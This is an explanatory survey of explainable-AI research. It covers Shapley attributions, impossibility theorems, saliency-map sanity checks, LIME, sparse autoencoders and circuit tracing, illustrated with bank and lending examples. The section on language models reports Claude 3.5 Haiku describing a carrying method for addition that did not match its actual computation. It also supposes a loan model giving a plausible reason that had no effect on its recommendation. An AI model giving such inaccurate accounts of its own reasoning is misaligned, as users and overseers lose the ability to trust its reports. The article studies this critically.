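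Rao proves that the best local explanation of a given length is never worse, on average, than the best explanation of the whole model, because an explanation that works everywhere also works locally. The length saved by explaining locally grows with the number of inputs. One way to approximate a smoothly varying model everywhere is to divide each input's range into ten bands and record the score for every combination. This takes 100 entries with two inputs and 10 billion with ten. Real data usually fill only a small part of this space, so the explanation can be shorter. In Rao's example, data with 1,000 inputs lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, and the exponent that determines how the explanation's length grows is 10 instead of 1,000.

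*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, all approximate the model near one input. They differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error.

Local accuracy doesn't make an explanation useful, however. If the model's score can't change faster than a certain rate, it stays nearly constant for payments similar enough to the one in question. Rao uses this to show that a very short local explanation exists, namely "the score here is about 0.8". (He claims that explanations for larger neighbourhoods need hardly be longer, because each neighbourhood can be divided into patches with one constant per patch, but he doesn't count the bits needed to store the constants.) The customer already knew the score, though, and *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind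 of case to show that a perfectly faithful explanation can still be useless.

### What the claim about regulation assumes

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error at the same time. This follows only if, as he assumes, human understanding has a limit that can be stated in bits and sufficiently capable models must exceed it. The perfect chess program is a counterexample to the second assumption, since it is short but plays chess as well as possible.

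His argument also depends on the error becoming serious as models get further beyond the human limit. He cites his minimum for the worst-case error, but the six-decimal risk score shows that this minimum doesn't grow. Finally, he assumes that regulators want one explanation that covers every possible input, but someone like Ana mostly needs one that covers her own case.

If a regulator sets both a maximum length and a maximum error for explanations, some models may have no explanation that meets both limits. But there is no general procedure for computing Kolmogorov complexity, so the regulator couldn't use the theory to identify those models.

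### Dividing the credit between phone and card

Instead of a rule, the bank could give each customer a feature attribution, with one number for the phone and one for the card. A popular way to calculate these numbers is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members.

The calculation starts from a reference payment. The bank changes the features one at a time from their reference values to the customer's actual values, and notes how much the output moves at each step. Because the result can depend on the order, it repeats this for every possible order and averages. For a model with n features, the value of feature j is

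φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of features other than j, and |S| is the number of features in the set. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the customer's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before j.

If a flag counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the output for a traveller whose phone and card are both abroad is 0. Suppose the reference is a customer with both at home, whose output is also 0.

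- If the phone changes first, the output goes from 0 to 1, and then the card takes it back to 0. The phone gets +1 and the card gets −1.
- If the card changes first, the card gets +1 and the phone gets −1.

On average, each feature gets 0.

If the reference is instead a customer whose phone is abroad and whose card is at home, the starting output is 1, because the model flags that customer. The phone already has the traveller's value, so it contributes 0 in either order. Changing the card to the traveller's value takes the output from 1 to 0 in both orders, so the card contributes −1.

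Both calculations are correct, but they compare the traveller with different people. One compares her with a customer at home. The model gives the same result for both, so there is no difference to attribute to her phone or card. The other compares her with someone whose phone is abroad but whose card is not. She avoids the flag that person would get because her card is abroad too.

The model would flag a traveller whose phone and card are both away from home if only one of them were back, but if she sees two zeros, she will probably conclude that the bank ignores her location. With two yes-or-no inputs, there are 16 possible models, and eight of them let her payment through. Of those eight, only two give her a pair of zeros, the bank's model and one that never flags anything.

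The choice of reference matters just as much in larger models. Engineers often set every feature to zero, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that what zero means can be arbitrary. If a medical model codes women as 0 and men as 1, an all-zeros reference is a woman who is zero centimetres tall. Using average values avoids that problem, but then the height of anyone of average height gets an attribution of zero, however heavily the model relies on height. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that tables of data about people or transactions rarely have a neutral reference at all.

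SHAP, the most widely used software for this, usually averages over many references drawn from real data. Suppose 97% of payments have both phone and card at home, and each of the other three combinations accounts for 1%. The traveller's phone and card then get −0.01 each. These values are tiny because few payments have a different output from hers, even though changing either feature would reverse her result.

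Supporters of Shapley values often cite a proof that no other way of dividing credit has the same set of desirable properties. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reply that the many ways of applying Shapley values to a model give such different answers that the uniqueness result is meaningless. Some versions even give credit to features that the model never uses. They propose a version with a single fixed reference, as in the traveller's case, and prove uniqueness for that version, but somebody still has to choose the reference. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method involves such choices and provide a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Even printing "compared with a customer at home" next to the zeros would help the bank's traveller.

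### When attributions do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that the traveller's problem is a general one. Their theorems, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, apply to any attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output for the reference inputs. The traveller's do: 0 + 0 equals 0 − 0, and 0 − 1 equals 0 − 1.
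- **Linearity.** If the model simply adds together a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the reference to the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who wants to know how the output would change if one feature moved a little and the others stayed the same. They assume that the feature varies continuously and that some of the reference data lie outside the range the user is asking about. They also assume that the possible models include ones that behave in any specified way near the input and follow straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

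For example, suppose a fraud model uses the amount of a payment, the reference is $20, and a customer spends $100. Model A's risk score climbs steadily from 0.2 at $20 to 0.5 at $100, and keeps climbing. Model B's score climbs from 0.2 at $20 to 0.6 at $80, then falls, passing 0.5 at $100. By completeness, the attribution for the amount is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 under both models. But spending a few dollars more would raise the score under model A and lower it under model B, so the customer can't tell from the 0.3 which would happen.

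The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both. Two models that behave differently can therefore have the same attribution. When someone tries to tell two behaviours apart from the attribution alone, the chance of correctly recognising one plus the chance of correctly recognising the other can't exceed 1 in the worst case, and a coin toss already achieves that (0.5 + 0.5).

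An attribution can still be right, but a user who knows only that the model is some neural network has no guarantee of doing better than chance by relying on it. Bilodeau and colleagues offer some evidence that the problem isn't confined to contrived cases, though the models people train might be less prone to it than the ones in the proof. For one very simple family of curves, the sign of the attribution is wrong about the direction of change at least a quarter of the time on average. In their experiments on eight datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients mostly performed close to random guessing.

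The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer. It also doesn't apply to the gradient, the slope of the output at the input. The gradient involves no reference and is reliable for questions about sufficiently small changes.

The most practical alternative is to query the model directly. To find out whether the card's location affects the decision on the traveller's payment, the bank can run the payment again with the card at home. The model then flags it, so the location matters. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated queries work in general if the output can't change too abruptly. In their example, they test whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can move a model's output by more than 1%. About 20,000 queries detect this over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For a single feature, their formula gives a 92% detection rate with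 five queries, but the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

Unlike the bank, the traveller usually can't run these queries. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study outsiders who pool the decisions and explanations they receive and check whether the explanations are consistent. The paper proves bounds on how many queries this check takes.

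### Later results and possible ways out

Günther and colleagues extend the negative results to methods that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not cover. They start from the set of models that the recipient considers possible. The model's output rules out some of these, and they call an explanation *informative* if it makes the remaining set less complex. They measure a set's complexity by how well its members can fit random labels. They prove that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, and that gradients are uninformative if it could be any differentiable function.

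SHAP becomes informative if the recipient knows that the tree is shallow. The fraud model is such a tree, so the traveller's two zeros narrowed eight possibilities to two. Günther and colleagues also show that a provider can make gradient explanations informative by guaranteeing that they hold for all nearby inputs. The bank would do something similar if it said "the card's location decides the matter for every customer whose phone is at home".

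Their definition is demanding, though. If Ana's lender truthfully tells her that it would have accepted her without the missed payment, she learns what the model does with one other application. If the model could be almost anything, this fact leaves the set of remaining possible models as complex as before, so it counts as uninformative even though it may be the one thing she wanted to know.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, considers what happens when features overlap, as income and the ratio of debt to income do. A lender that retrains its model from a different random start may get one that is equally accurate but relies on income instead of the ratio. A ranking that is faithful to each model will then reverse the order of the two features, and a ranking that stays the same will be wrong about one of the models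 unless it reports a tie. The preprint recommends averaging the attributions of about 25 retrained models and accepting ties. But the lender makes its decisions with one model, and the average may not describe it.

Other researchers drop one of the assumptions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) rejects completeness as too restrictive but keeps linearity. It starts with models so simple that their attributions are uncontroversial, then adds those attributions together to get the attributions of complex models. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof doesn't apply to the new attributions, but this alone doesn't guarantee that they answer a user's question.

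*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) scores groups of features instead of scoring each feature separately. It proves that single-feature attributions can fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, and that group attributions can succeed. The fraud model shows why this might help. Neither the phone's location nor the card's means much alone, but the bank can describe the pair exactly: "We flag a payment when either your phone or your card is abroad and the other is at home." This explanation is short and true of every customer, and the traveller can see at once why her payment went through.

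The call-centre rules failed because they left out the comparison between phone and card, and the bank could fix them by putting it back. That comparison was easy to spot in a table with only two inputs. In a network with a few hundred inputs and millions of weights, engineers would have to search for the combinations that matter, and none of these theorems guarantees that people would recognise any of them.

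## Tests of explanation methods on models whose workings are known

The impossibility theorems show that explanation methods can mislead. Measuring how often they do requires comparing explanations with the actual reasons for a model's outputs, and nobody knows those reasons for a large network. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) notes that evaluators rarely have a correct answer to check an explanation against, and that a post-hoc explanation of a single output is never completely faithful.

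Researchers can test an explanation method by building a model whose workings they already know. For example, if every training photo of a car has a small white square in the corner, a network can learn to identify cars by the square, and a good explanation should then point to it. Researchers can also replace a trained network's weights with random numbers, which erases what it learned, and check whether the explanation changes.

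### How LIME fits its simple model

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that fits a short weighted sum to a model's behaviour around one input. For example, a developer might use LIME to investigate why a model that sorts newsgroup messages into "atheism" and "Christianity" put a particular message under atheism.

1. LIME lists the words in the message and treats each one as either present or absent.
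2. It makes thousands of copies of the message and deletes a random selection of words from each.
3. It runs every copy through the model and records the probability of "atheism".
4. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original message and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Copies that have lost most of their words count for little.
5. It selects a few words, perhaps ten, and finds the number for each that makes the following total as small as possible:

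Σ (weight of copy) × (model's output − weighted sum)².

For a picture, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a model that correctly classified 94% of the messages held back from training. LIME gave high importance to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The model's accuracy was only 57.3% on ordinary web pages about the two subjects.

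LIME's usefulness here doesn't show how faithful it is in general. To measure faithfulness, Ribeiro and colleagues trained two kinds of readable model on book and DVD reviews, each using at most ten words for any one review. LIME recovered more than 90% of the words the models used.

This was a fairly easy test, because one of the two kinds of model, logistic regression, is built on a weighted sum, so LIME's stand-in already had the right form. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum may not fit a model that is strongly nonlinear even close to the input. Some reasons also don't correspond to any patch of a picture, as when a model labels sepia photographs "retro" because of the colour of the whole image. LIME can at least measure how well its sum fits the altered copies, and a developer can show that figure to users.

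### How a computer draws a saliency map

LIME only needs to run the model, but a saliency map also uses the network's weights. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a model that simply multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. In that model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far more complicated, but for tiny changes to one picture it behaves almost like a weighted sum. The slope of the score at each pixel takes the place of the weight:

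w = ∂S/∂I, calculated at the picture I₀,

where S is the network's score for a class such as "dog". The computer works backwards from the score through the layers and gets every slope in a single pass. A colour pixel has three slopes, for red, green and blue. The map ignores their signs and shows the largest, so the bright pixels are the ones where a small change would affect the "dog" score most.

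Maps like this are often speckled, and researchers have devised many variants:

- SmoothGrad averages the maps of many copies of the picture with random noise added.
- Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients is closely related.
- Guided Backpropagation discards negative slopes on the way back through the network.
- Grad-CAM stops at one of the network's later layers and produces a coarser heat map.

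Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps by using them to locate objects in photographs. They did fairly well, considering that the method was trained without marked object positions. But the test measures how well a map locates an object, such as a dog, whereas a faithful map should show whatever the network used, even if that was the grass around the dog.

### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, with random ones in 17 stages, starting at the output end, and redrew the maps at each stage. A map that depends on what the network learned should change drastically. They ran similar tests on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and clothing.

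The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the network. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, and from a combination of it with Grad-CAM, stayed the same however much of the network was scrambled. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. In their maps of a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several stages of scrambling, but the signs of the pixels' values had become meaningless. When the ranking of the pixels took signs into account, the correlation between the old and new rankings fell to about zero almost immediately.

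The outline survives because these methods multiply each slope by the value of its pixel. In an image of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel has the value zero, so its product is zero whatever the slope, and the digit shows up even if the slopes are random. Adebayo and colleagues compare the maps that failed to the output of an edge detector, a basic image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model.

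In another check, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7. The networks memorised these labels with over 95% accuracy but could only guess on new images. The maps produced by Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a 0. Someone looking at such a map could easily think the network had recognised the digit.

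A method that fails these checks can't help anyone debug a model, but one that passes may not help either. A program that used the network's weights to generate random dots would pass, because its picture would change completely whenever the weights did. Researchers still use the weight check on newer designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image classifier built for interpretability, and the maps changed a great deal when the weights were randomized.

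### Planting a shortcut

A planted shortcut is a more demanding test because there is a right answer to find. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted every bird in their training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network could classify the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy. A faithful map should therefore highlight the background.

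They scored 15 methods by how closely each method's maps resembled one that highlighted only the background, where 1 is a perfect match and two random images score close to 0. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. A more lenient standard used each method's own map of the empty background, so it partly compared the methods with themselves. All 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on that standard, and one method that scored 0.98 on it scored 0.075 on the strict one.

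The maps were worse at revealing wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels on 10% of the training images and compared the maps for those images with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so a developer probably couldn't have picked out the mislabelled images from their maps.

In these tests the researchers knew what the shortcut was. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the developer doesn't know about the shortcut. In one experiment, they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of all the children in the youngest group, so that a network estimating bone age could rely on the tag. They counted a network as relying on it only if adding the tag to other X-rays switched the answer to the youngest group more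 than 85% of the time. They did the same with dog breeds, and compared these networks with ones that ignored the tag. The table shows how closely each method's maps of tagged images matched a map that highlights only the tag.

| Method | X-rays, network uses tag | X-rays, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
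| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods pick out the tag when the network uses it, but they also tend to pick it out when the network ignores it. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps match the tag better for the network that ignores it. The difference between the two networks is larger on the X-rays, but a developer with only one network and one map can't make that comparison.

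A developer who doesn't suspect the tag might also look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps on such images and concluded that the maps would not alert her. For every method except Guided Backpropagation, though, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, so the maps did differ. But she would need a sound copy of the network to notice, and the difference might not point to the tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts after all.

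Every method performed poorly when the shortcut was a slight blur in the background, even though the researchers knew what to look for. Real shortcuts can be just as diffuse. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on which type of scanner had taken the X-ray, and there is no obvious part of the image for a heat map to highlight in that case.

### When methods disagree

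Many developers run several explanation methods on the same prediction and must decide what to do when the results conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the results conflict.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset held seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants, and the model predicted their COMPAS risk group. The methods agreed fairly well on which five facts mattered most. That isn't very impressive, because any two lists of five out of seven share at least three items, and two random lists would share about 71% of their items on average. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants.

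On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, agreement depended on which methods were compared. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad showed almost no agreement, with a correlation of 0.001.

Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct. Suppose a lender calculates risk as 5 × missed payments + 1 × credit cards, and an applicant has one missed payment and eight cards. The gradient is 5 for missed payments and 1 for cards, so it ranks missed payments first. Gradient × input gives 5 and 8, so it ranks cards first. One more missed payment would raise her score more than one more card would, but her cards account for more of her current score. Krishna and colleagues found the same division. Gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and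 gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other.

A developer could therefore settle some disagreements by deciding which question she wants answered. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on, and few used this approach. The participants chose the version of SHAP in 67% of disagreements and gradient × input in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better.

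Choosing between explanations by intuition is risky when the purpose is to find a model's faults. If the model relies on something absurd, a faithful explanation will look absurd, and the developer may discard it for one that looks more sensible.

Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses involved arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving the conflict. That figure comes from only 14 people, who had met the problem in their own work. Seven had a personal rule, five didn't know what to do, and two tried to measure which explanation was more faithful.

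### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks could help developers make better choices between explanation methods, but they haven't identified one that is best overall. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tested attribution methods on tables of data and found that none was best under all conditions. It recommends that software that builds models automatically should let users see which attribution method it uses and how faithful that method has proved.

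A demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) plants a shortcut by adding a white square, five pixels wide, to the corner of every training image of a car. On test images with the square, the brightest point falls on that corner in 96% of plain saliency maps and 100% of Grad-CAM maps. On images without the square, it still falls there in 56% of plain saliency maps and 92% of Grad-CAM maps.

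Grad-CAM's 92% is more encouraging than the hospital-tag results, since it suggests that a map can reveal a shortcut even in an image that doesn't contain it. But this is one small demonstration with a conspicuous marker, and the experimenter knew which corner to check. A developer who didn't know might dismiss a bright patch in an empty corner as noise.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) varied how often a planted patch appeared in the training images. As the patch became more common, the network relied on it more, and a larger share of the pixels rated most important fell inside it. This result is useful because developers need to know how much a model relies on a shortcut, as well as whether it does.

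*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports a negative result for heat maps on systems that detect AI-generated pictures, but limits this conclusion to that task. It also criticises papers that print only a few example maps, because readers can't tell whether a map is informative or just highlights the same area in every picture.

Even when a model's workings are known, researchers still have to define what counts as a correct explanation. *XAI-Units* (2025) gives the formula of each of its test models, but its true attributions still depend on a choice of reference input. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines a feature's importance by how changing the input affects the output. Many explanation methods work in the same way, so this definition may favour them.

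### Finding faults with an imperfect explanation

A developer doesn't always need a fully faithful explanation. If LIME lists "Posting" among the reasons a classifier labeled a message atheist, she knows something is wrong with the training data, even if the weight LIME gives the word is inaccurate.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the explanation method LIME on a deliberately bad classifier. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to call anything in snow a wolf. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without explanations and then with LIME's. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25. The study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some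 students might have noticed the snow anyway, but the change is large.

In another of their experiments, people with no training in machine learning read LIME's explanations of the newsgroup model and marked words for the model to ignore. After three rounds, about 11 minutes in total, the retrained models were much more accurate on ordinary web pages.

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues also somewhat supports this defence. They asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without explanations, the median rating was 4 even for a classifier that relied on a planted shortcut. With SmoothGrad maps, that classifier's median rating was 3, although nobody had warned these participants about shortcuts. A sound classifier still got 4. Participants did not firmly reject the faulty classifier, as Adebayo and colleagues stress, but the maps did make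 them more doubtful.

A developer who suspects a particular shortcut, such as a hospital tag, can test the model directly by pasting the tag onto other X-rays. Explanations are most valuable before that, when she doesn't yet know what to suspect. The tests suggest that explanations can help if the shortcut is visible in the images she inspects, but are unreliable if it is absent or spread across the whole picture. She may do better by examining many maps together. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between models across a whole dataset.

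None of these scores carries over directly to a model in use. LIME's 90% score on models limited to ten words doesn't mean that 90% of what it reports about a hospital's X-ray network is true. That network may combine thousands of features, and nobody has a list of its real reasons to check against. It may also have faults that no researcher has thought to plant. The hospital can still scramble its own network's weights to rule out methods that ignore them, and plant a shortcut in a copy to see which methods find it. Someone like Ana, who receives one explanation of one refusal, can't run either test.

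## Studies of whether large language models can be explained

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Like the hospital's X-ray network, it comes with no list of the real reasons for its output. But it can explain in English what it writes, and researchers can compare those explanations with the calculations inside it.

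Suppose Ana's lender gives her application to a language model, which recommends a refusal and adds, "The recent missed payment suggests a high risk." A loan officer might write the same sentence, but the model produced it by predicting likely text. Remarks about missed payments often follow loan refusals, so the model could have written this one even if the missed payment had no effect on its recommendation.

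### How a network can hold more concepts than neurons

Researchers also call the units in a network's layers neurons, and they call the number a neuron outputs its activation. The obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI used this approach on InceptionV1, an early image classifier, and described a neuron that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Neurons that seem to have several unrelated functions are called "polysemantic", and they make it hard to interpret a network one neuron at a time.

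The best-known explanation for them is superposition, the subject of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). On this account, a network represents each concept as a pattern across several neurons, which lets it represent more concepts than it has neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts:

| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Loan | −0.5 | 0.87 |
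| Rain | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can check for a concept by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that concept's row and adding the results. If the text is about a cat, the activations are 1 and 0, so the check for "cat" gives 1 and the checks for "loan" and "rain" both give −0.5. If the later layer sets negative results to zero, all three checks are correct.

If the text is about a cat and a loan, the two patterns add up to 0.5 and 0.87. The checks for "cat" and "loan" then give about 0.5 each, so the network registers both concepts at only half strength. Storing an extra concept causes this interference, but it does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together. If each appears independently in one passage out of a thousand, a given pair appears together in one out of a million. With thousands of neurons, a network can store many more patterns than it has neurons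 while keeping the interference between any two of them small.

Someone who inspects only neuron 1 will see its activation change for cats, loans and rain, and may conclude that the neuron has no coherent meaning.

But polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible causes. The simplest is that the patterns representing concepts don't line up with individual neurons. For example, two neurons could represent two concepts, with both neurons positive for "cat", but one positive and the other negative for "loan". Both neurons respond to both concepts, even though there are as many neurons as concepts and no interference.

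### Separating the concepts with a sparse autoencoder

If superposition is the problem, researchers need to recover the network's activation patterns, which they call features. (In a credit model, a feature is instead an input such as income.) A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network used to find these patterns.

1. The researcher runs a huge amount of text through the language model and records the activations of one layer. Call one such set of numbers x.
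2. The autoencoder converts x into a longer list of numbers, f, with one entry for each candidate feature. It multiplies x by a table of weights, adds constants and sets any negative results to zero.
3. It uses a second table of weights to turn f back into an approximation of x, written x̂.
4. Training adjusts both tables to make the following total as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activations. The second is a penalty that grows with the total activity of the features, and the researcher chooses its weight, λ. The penalty pushes most entries of f to zero, which is why the autoencoder is called "sparse". In the two-neuron example, a successful autoencoder would turn the activations 1 and 0 into "cat: 1, loan: 0, rain: 0".

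5. Finally, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate each feature most and gives it a label.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied this to a very small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They extracted thousands of features, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences, and many were much easier to label than the neurons.

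The penalty builds a preference for simple explanations into the tool. A larger λ gives shorter lists of active features but a poorer reconstruction, so researchers face the choice between completeness and interpretability that Gilpin and colleagues described. For large models, the reconstruction loses a considerable amount. Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they ran GPT-4 on the reconstructed activations, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

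The labels also turned out to be less reliable than they first seemed. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how the optimism faded in 2024 and 2025. Different teams mapped the same model and got different features. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to religion. Autoencoders also do poorly on a version of the scrambled-weights test, because the usual summary scores can look much the same when researchers train them on language models with random weights as when they train them on trained models.

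In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team then tested whether the features were useful for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team compared detectors built from autoencoder features with a linear probe, one of the simplest tools available. To build a probe, a researcher records a layer's activations for harmful and harmless requests and fits a single weighted sum that tells them apart. The probe did better, especially on kinds of request that were missing from the training data. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

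Chris Potts, in *Methodological disaster zone*, mentions that sparse autoencoders also did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in a language model and steering its output. The features may still be meaningful despite these results. A list of them might reveal a problem that nobody had thought to look for, whereas a probe can only find something the researcher already has examples of. But if a feature were the model's concept of harmful intent, a detector built on it should have worked at least as well as the probe.

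### Tracing a calculation

A list of active features doesn't show how one feature leads to another. Anthropic's researchers addressed this in 2025 with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps a model takes from a prompt to the next token.

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues start with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations, while a transcoder learns to predict the output of the layer's neurons from their input. The researchers can then replace the neurons with the transcoder's features. They report that the resulting model picked the same next token as the original in only about half of cases.

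For a single prompt, the researchers add terms that correct the features' errors, so that the stand-in gives exactly the original output. They also hold fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another. A feature's direct effect on a later feature is then its activation times the weight that connects them, and the effects add together. The computer draws an arrow for each effect and deletes the weak ones. The researchers then group features that seem to have the same meaning, which takes judgment.

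The graph describes the stand-in model, so researchers test it on the original. If the graph shows that a group of features matters, switching them off should change the output as the graph predicts. The Anthropic researcher Emmanuel Ameisen, interviewed for O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, compares this to biology because it is more like studying a mouse than checking a program.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was the sum 36 + 59, which the model answered correctly without writing out any working. The graph had two main routes:

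- One route handled rough sizes. It combined "a number somewhere near 36" with "a number somewhere near 59" to get a total of roughly 88 to 97.
- The other handled only the last digits. It combined "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5".

Of the numbers from 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5, so the rough route doesn't have to be accurate to the last digit. The procedure doesn't involve carrying a one. The last-digit features also appeared in other settings, such as working out the year a journal published a particular volume.

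When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it gave the method that schools teach: 6 + 9 makes 15, carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 makes 9. This method is correct, but it doesn't match the trace. The model had learned to describe addition from people's descriptions of it, and had separately learned how to get sums right. Nothing in its training required its description to match the method it used.

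A user who believed the explanation would also mispredict the model's errors. People who add by hand often forget to carry the one, and get 85 instead of 95. A model that combines a rough total with a last digit would be more likely to go wrong when its rough total was off.

The same study found evidence of planning. Asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" before it began the second line, then ended the line with that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the line ended in "habit" instead. Describing the model as merely choosing one word at a time would be true of its output but would miss this apparent planning.

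These examples are the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, a graph leaves out part of the computation, including why attention moved the information it did. Anthropic said at the time that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph of a prompt with only tens of words. A bank could use such graphs to investigate a worrying pattern, but it couldn't promise Ana a trace of how the model reached her refusal, because her file would run to thousands of words and the attempt would probably fail.

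### Are the neurons readable after all?

Autoencoders and transcoders are necessary only if neurons are too tangled to read. Nick Cammarata, who co-authored the 2020 work on InceptionV1, now thinks they mostly aren't. In his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that he and others had misread the early evidence. He presents the essay as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

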